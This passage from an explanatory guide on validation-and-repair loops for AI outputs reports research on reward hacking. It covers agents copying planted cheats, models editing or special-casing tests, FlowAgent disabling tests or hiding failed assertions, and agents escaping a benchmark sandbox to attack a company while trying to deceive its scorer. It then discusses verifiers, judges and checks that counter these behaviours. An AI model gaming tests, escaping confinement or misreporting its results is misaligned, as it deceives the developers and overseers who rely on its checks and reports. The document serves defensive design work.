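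Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no labels. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

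In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and an honest program could never pass. But agents have also cooperated on shortcuts outside such experiments. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a security benchmark's isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

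A repair loop with only one agent can have a similar problem, because the conversation serves as the shared record. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation. Their rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Starting each task in a new conversation is therefore safer than working through a queue of tasks in one conversation.

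### What reduces it

Instructions can have a large effect, but the effect varies by model and task. Zhong and colleagues compared loose prompts with a strict one that told the model to stop at a flawed test and not to fit its code to the tests. They also tried giving the model a phrase it could use to end the run and call for a person. All the figures are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Impossible tasks passed |
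|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | short exercises | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Strict prompt | short exercises | o3 | over 85% → 33% |
| Strict prompt | repositories | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Strict prompt | repositories | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
| Strict prompt and a way to call a person | repositories | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Strict prompt and a way to call a person | repositories | o3 | 49% → 12% |

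The strict prompt alone did little on the repository tasks. When the model could also end the run by stopping, GPT-5 and o3 improved greatly, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Most repair loops don't give the model this option. They keep returning the same failed test, and the model can finish early only by passing it. A developer could let the model dispute the diagnostic and have the loop send those cases to a person. This would also catch some false rejections, but the model would give up too easily on a few tasks.

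The security exercises had a similar outcome. In Kouremetis's audit, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four models cheated more with an instruction against it than without one. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test environment, so a rule against one shortcut can lead models to another.

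Newer models may respond better to the instruction. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose with it from 24.0% to 31.6%.

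Protecting the tests doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, and performance on the ordinary tasks recovered. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing, but it did not prevent special-casing. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Vaid recommends a compromise for teams of agents, in which the system labels work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

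## How can a loop catch errors of meaning?

A loop can catch many errors of meaning if its checks use information that the model's draft did not depend on, such as a catalogue, an independent second draft or the user's answer to a question. Every such check misses some errors, and most also reject some correct artifacts, so the right combination of checks depends on how serious a mistake would be.

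### Four layers for the room booking

The booking loop could check each artifact in four layers, starting with the cheapest:

| Layer | What the loop compares the artifact with | Error it catches | Error that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | the schema | "twelve" as the number of attendees | Birch for 12 people |
| Facts and rules | the room catalogue and calendar | Birch for 12 people | 15 December instead of 8 December |
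| Request | the user's sentence and the date of writing | 15 December instead of 8 December | a possible reading that the user didn't intend |
| User | the user's answer to a question | the unintended reading | a mistake that the user overlooks |

An enforced schema covers most of the first layer. The second layer is a domain verifier, ordinary code that looks up how many people each room holds and which rooms are free, and can also check that the meeting ends after it starts.

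For this booking, the third layer can be ordinary code too. The schema could require the model to copy the user's words for the date, "next Tuesday", into a separate field. Code would confirm that the words appear in the request and calculate the date from them. On Friday, 4 December, the result is 8 December, so a booking for the 15th would fail. This works only for phrases the developer anticipated, so it wouldn't help with "the Tuesday after Anna gets back".

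If the user had written on Monday, 7 December, "next Tuesday" could have meant the following day or the 15th. Rereading the sentence cannot settle this, so the loop should ask, "Do you mean tomorrow (8 December) or 15 December?" Questions help, but according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), errors persist for new or ambiguous requirements even when a system asks users to clarify them.

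### Checking facts and rules

Li recommends a similar sequence for restaurant agents, after finding orders that satisfied the schema but ignored an allergy. The system first enforces the schema, then checks the order against the menu and a safety policy. It fails closed, so it does not execute an order the verifier rejects. Li also recommends storing each output with the verifier's decision, so that developers can rerun old cases after a change.

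A domain verifier can be wrong, especially if a model wrote it. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes one that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a shop's customer-service task. The verifier had to recognise an order with three office items. Its keyword list included "keyboard" and "chair" but not "headphones", so it counted only two office items and rejected a correct result.

Some useful rules need no outside data. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests checking that an invoice's line items add up to the subtotal and that its date comes before the due date. Such rules catch many misread numbers, but they miss wrong values that happen to be consistent.

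*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how several layers of checks work together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels and filled in 76 fields. A program then used some of the values to decide where later tests should vibrate the panels less. Before the program ran, six checks covered the units, the physics, a supporting quote for each value, agreement between the two models, the measurement files, and whether the values suited the prediction model in the next step.

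One of the 20 completed sets of values contained an error that would have substantially changed the decision. Qwen-plus had copied accelerations in metres per second squared and labelled them as multiples of gravity, which made them almost ten times too large. Five of the six checks rejected these values, and a second request limited to the affected fields produced the correct values.

The researchers also planted 16 errors in fields that the program used, because real ones were rare. The table, which excludes the measurement files, shows three rules for combining the quote check with the second model.

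| A value passes if | Planted errors let through | Correct sets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| the quote check or the other model supports it | 2 of 16 | 0 of 23 |
| the other model agrees | 0 of 16 | 0 of 23 |
| neither the quote check nor the other model objects | 0 of 16 | 4 of 23 |

The two errors that got through were omissions, a missing test direction and a missing aborted run. Everything still in the answer had a genuine quote, so only the other model's answer revealed what was missing. The perfect scores in the second row probably overstate how well the method works, since all the data came from one test campaign and the researchers developed the checks partly on the same outputs.

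### Tracing values to the source

A quote check is good at catching invented values, such as 10 attendees when the user gave no number. The model must quote the words that support each value, and code confirms that those words occur in the source. *BatteryLake* (2026), a paper on collecting battery data, also requires the model to leave a field empty if no source states the value.

However, a genuine quote may not support the value entered in that field. Qwen-plus entered 65 g as the level at which a vibration test should be aborted, but the records gave "65 g" as a limit on the panels' response. The general quote check passed this value, and only an extra rule that looked for words about aborting removed it.

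Tracing also works better for numbers than for prose. *VERDICT* (2026) extracts data from scientific articles. Of its 235 numbers, 231 appeared in the source, though 15 of those were in the wrong field. Only about half of its 653 text snippets had strong support.

The main drawback of quote checks is that they can reject correct values, because models often shorten the supporting quotes. Wu and colleagues' strictest quote check removed 61 values, 53 of which were correct. When a quote fails the check, it is therefore better to ask the model again than to delete the value.

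### Translating the artifact back into plain language

A program or formal statement can rarely be traced to a single phrase. Back-translation is an alternative in which one model describes the artifact in plain language without seeing the request, and another compares the description with the request. In an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a function was supposed to remove the first element of a list, but its formal contract described removing the last. The comparison exposed the difference.

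They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The comparison here is with a single call that gave Sonnet both the requirement and the formal statement, with the same advice about what to look for. Some of the error rates are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Dafny: wrong accepted | Dafny: correct rejected | Lean: wrong accepted | Lean: correct rejected |
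|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 7.7% | 14.4% | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| Back-translation | 5.5% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

Back-translation reduced both false rejections and false acceptances on Dafny. On Lean, it rejected far fewer correct statements but accepted almost three times as many wrong ones. The paper's main score averages the two kinds of error, so the Lean result appears as an improvement of 4.7 points. For a developer who worries mainly about false acceptances, the single call is the better choice on Lean.

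The model that describes the formal statement must not see the requirement. When it did, the share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, probably because the descriptions echoed the requirement. The benefit also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of back-translation that also showed the judge the formal statement scored within a point of the single call. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which back-translation did clearly worse than a direct judge on Lean statements written by models.

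*Beyond LLM Judge* combines the two methods and requires both to find a statement faithful. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates the description back into formal language, then uses a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Equivalence does not prove that the first version was right, because a booking with the wrong date, say 15 December, would become a sentence about 15 December and then the same booking again.

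### Comparing independent drafts

If two models work from the same request without seeing each other's output, a disagreement between their drafts means at least one needs attention. *MANTRA* uses this idea to build tests from procedural manuals. GPT-5.4 separately writes a set of checks and a model of the procedure. A solver then searches for sequences of actions that one permits and the other forbids, and the loop repairs the conflicts in up to five rounds.

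Of 703 generated test cases, 297 passed automatically. The researchers read all 297 and removed 12, mostly for technical faults. They found none in which both versions contained the same invented rule. The loop could not clear the other 406 cases without human help, though they were not necessarily wrong.

A disagreement can also mean that the instructions are unclear. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) ran several extraction systems on the same documents and sorted the conflicts by cause. If more than one reading of a field was defensible, they rewrote the field's description. If only one reading was defensible, a reviewer settled the value. A booking loop could similarly prompt the user for clarification when two drafts disagree and both readings are reasonable.

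### Using a second model as judge

A judge reads the artifact and the request and decides whether they match. Judges' error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a model that had 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected) on competition mathematics. A specialised mathematics model accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini judged answers to questions about supplied documents and missed between 9% and 22% of the answers that repeated a planted false claim.

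A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it catches errors. If 95% of artifacts are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate and catches no errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the judge accepts wrong artifacts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) adds that this test must use errors made by the author model, since a judge may spot random mistakes but miss the ones that model tends to make.

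A judge that shares the author's misunderstanding will approve the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. The *Eval-Pair Matrix* results don't show a consistent bias of this kind, so the bias may depend on the task.

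A different model can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised grading model was confidently wrong. Language-model judges gave the same answer as the grading model in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and estimated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for correlated votes gives the same result:

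```
effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
                 = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5
```

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Requiring every judge to approve has a similar limit. Suppose a shared blind spot makes all the judges accept the same 10% of wrong artifacts, and each judge independently accepts 20% of the rest. One judge then accepts 28% of wrong artifacts and three together accept 10.7%, but no number of judges can bring the rate below 10%.

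A judge is therefore most useful when it reads evidence that the author didn't use. In the booking loop, a calendar showing the dates of the next few Tuesdays would probably help the judge more than a second opinion on the sentence alone.

### Tests and simulation

Running an artifact produces evidence that doesn't depend on another model's reading of it. Besides the hidden tests, a developer can use property-based tests, which generate many inputs and check a rule that should hold for all of them. For the booking model, changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in a request should move the date by one day. A model that is always a week late would pass this test, so the developer also needs some cases with known dates.

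Executable tests can catch errors that a model judge misses. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark of program specifications on which a model judge missed a quarter of the failures that an executable test caught.

Simulation runs the artifact in a copy of the setting where it will be used. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) applied it to programs that represent a supplier in automated planning with a retailer. Claude Sonnet 4 turned a plain-language description of the supplier's costs and limits into a mathematical model and then into code. OptiLoop had the code briefly exchange proposals with a trusted retailer program. It also scanned the code for problems such as a cost that appears in the data but not in the program.

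The language model then read this evidence and chose one of three actions:

- **Accept** the program if it behaves sensibly and no serious check has failed.
- **Patch the code** if the mistake is local, such as a missing output field. A patch is usually one or two lines.
- **Reformulate the problem** if the mathematical model is wrong, then generate new code from the corrected version.

If the model chose to accept a program despite a serious failure, a fixed rule changed the decision to reformulation.

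In one scenario, a supplier received 25 units of each product every week and paid a cost for each unit it made. The generated program treated production as an additional source of stock, so it could fill orders from the weekly deliveries and avoid the production cost by making nothing. The program ran and returned feasible plans, and checks of the code alone did not lead to a repair. But when the simulation raised the order from 30 units to 80, the supplier reported being better off, although the larger order should have raised its costs. OptiLoop reformulated the problem to remove the extra source of stock.

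The researchers tested four versions on 40 scenarios, with five runs each. A program counted as correct if it calculated the supplier's costs to within 0.1% of a reference program's figures.

| Version | Correct programs | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 45% | 2.0 | 36 s |
| With basic checks that the program runs | 66% | 3.6 | 51 s |
| With simulation and a choice of repair | 80% | 6.7 | 95 s |
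| Also with lessons from 40 training scenarios | 93% | 4.9 | 67 s |

Some of the gain from 66% to 80% may come from extra model calls, because Xu and colleagues did not give the simpler version the same number of calls. Lessons from earlier mistakes produced almost as large a gain and made the system cheaper to run. Several of the remaining failures involved ambiguous descriptions. Simulation can reveal that a program behaves oddly, but not always which interpretation the business intended. When the repair budget runs out, OptiLoop returns its best candidate even if it never accepted one, so a cautious user would need a separate rule for when to return no program.

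### Google's repair system in daily use

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which repairs failing tests at Google before developers submit their code. It uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google trained further on its own code. Developers typically edit their code again about 27 minutes after a failure, so FlowAgent gets at most 30 minutes and 100 tool calls. It shows a fix only after a final test run, because the model may wrongly report that the tests passed.

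Filters before the repair exclude cases such as unreliable tests, tests that were already failing and changes of more than 1,000 lines. Later filters discard a fix if the developer has already edited or submitted the code. The figures cover FlowAgent's use across Google since October 2025.

| Stage | Code changes |
|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 |
| Passed the first filters | 781,874 |
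| Received a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 |
| Had a fix shown to the developer | 295,508 |
| Had a fix that the developer opened | 65,069 |
| Had a fix that the developer applied | 28,554 |

Developers applied a fix in about 10% of the cases where FlowAgent showed one, and in 44% of the cases where they opened it. The 10% figure understates the fixes' quality, because some fixes arrived too late and some developers typed the same change themselves. In a separate review of 195 failures, three experienced developers judged 67% of the fixes correct.

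Some of the bad fixes passed the tests by weakening them. In these fixes, FlowAgent disabled a failing test, hid a failed assertion inside error-handling code, or undid the developer's change. The final test run could not catch them because it used the tests they had weakened. In interviews with nine developers, several praised the summaries of the failures and the fixes for tedious test code, but disabled tests frustrated them. Google is now adding a check for fixes that remove tests or reverse the developer's work.

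### When to refuse instead of repair

Automatic repair is safest when known facts allow only one correction. For example, clinical software may require "BID" for "twice a day" where a model has written "BD", and replacing the abbreviation doesn't change the meaning. Repair is riskier when the model could pass validation by changing a detail that only the user or another person knows.

Suppose a customer reports a peanut allergy and orders satay noodles. The verifier finds a conflict between the allergy field and the dish, and the loop prompts the model for a valid order. If the model clears the allergy field, the order passes, but the repair has hidden the conflict and the kitchen receives no warning. Li therefore recommends asking for clarification instead of automatically repairing safety-critical fields.

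The validator in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* can encourage such a repair. It requires "true" in two fields that record whether someone has checked for allergies and for drug interactions. If nobody has done one of these checks and the model writes "false", the validator reports an invalid value and sends the record back. The easiest repair is to write "true" anyway. The loop raised schema compliance from 89.0% to 99.0%, but the study did not evaluate clinical correctness. The paper classes 96% of the failures as format errors. That share may include some of these cases, because a "false" in either field counts as the same type of error as a wrong abbreviation.

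A better design would accept "false" as a valid report and block the treatment until a person or a trusted program has done the check. The loop can also lock values that the user has confirmed:

```
for field in confirmed_by_user:
    if repaired[field] != confirmed[field]:
        stop and ask the user
```

In the booking loop, this would protect the number of attendees. The schema also needs a way for the model to refuse, like the "no match" value suggested earlier for rooms.

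### What extra checks cost

Adding a check can do more harm than good, because false rejections can outnumber the errors caught. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 artifacts are wrong, and that a judge catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. It catches 40 errors and rejects 95 correct artifacts. Ignoring the cost of running it, the judge is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false rejection.

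If a better model reduces the share of wrong artifacts to 1%, the same judge catches 8 errors and rejects 99 correct artifacts. The check is then worthwhile only if an error does more than 12 times as much harm as a false rejection. A check that was useful with an older model may therefore not be worth keeping after an upgrade, unless the errors it prevents are serious.

FlowAgent used 643 billion tokens in total, or about 22.5 million for each change where a developer applied a fix. Google's filters limited token use by excluding seven in ten failing changes before the agent started.

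For the room booking, the catalogue lookup and the date calculation take almost no time or compute, so the loop can run them every time. Questions take more effort from users, who may start confirming without reading if they see too many. The loop should ask only when a request has two reasonable readings. A wrongly booked room is easy to cancel, so checking the booking with a second model may not be worth the false rejections. An order from someone with a severe allergy justifies a stricter policy, including a person's approval whenever the checks disagree.
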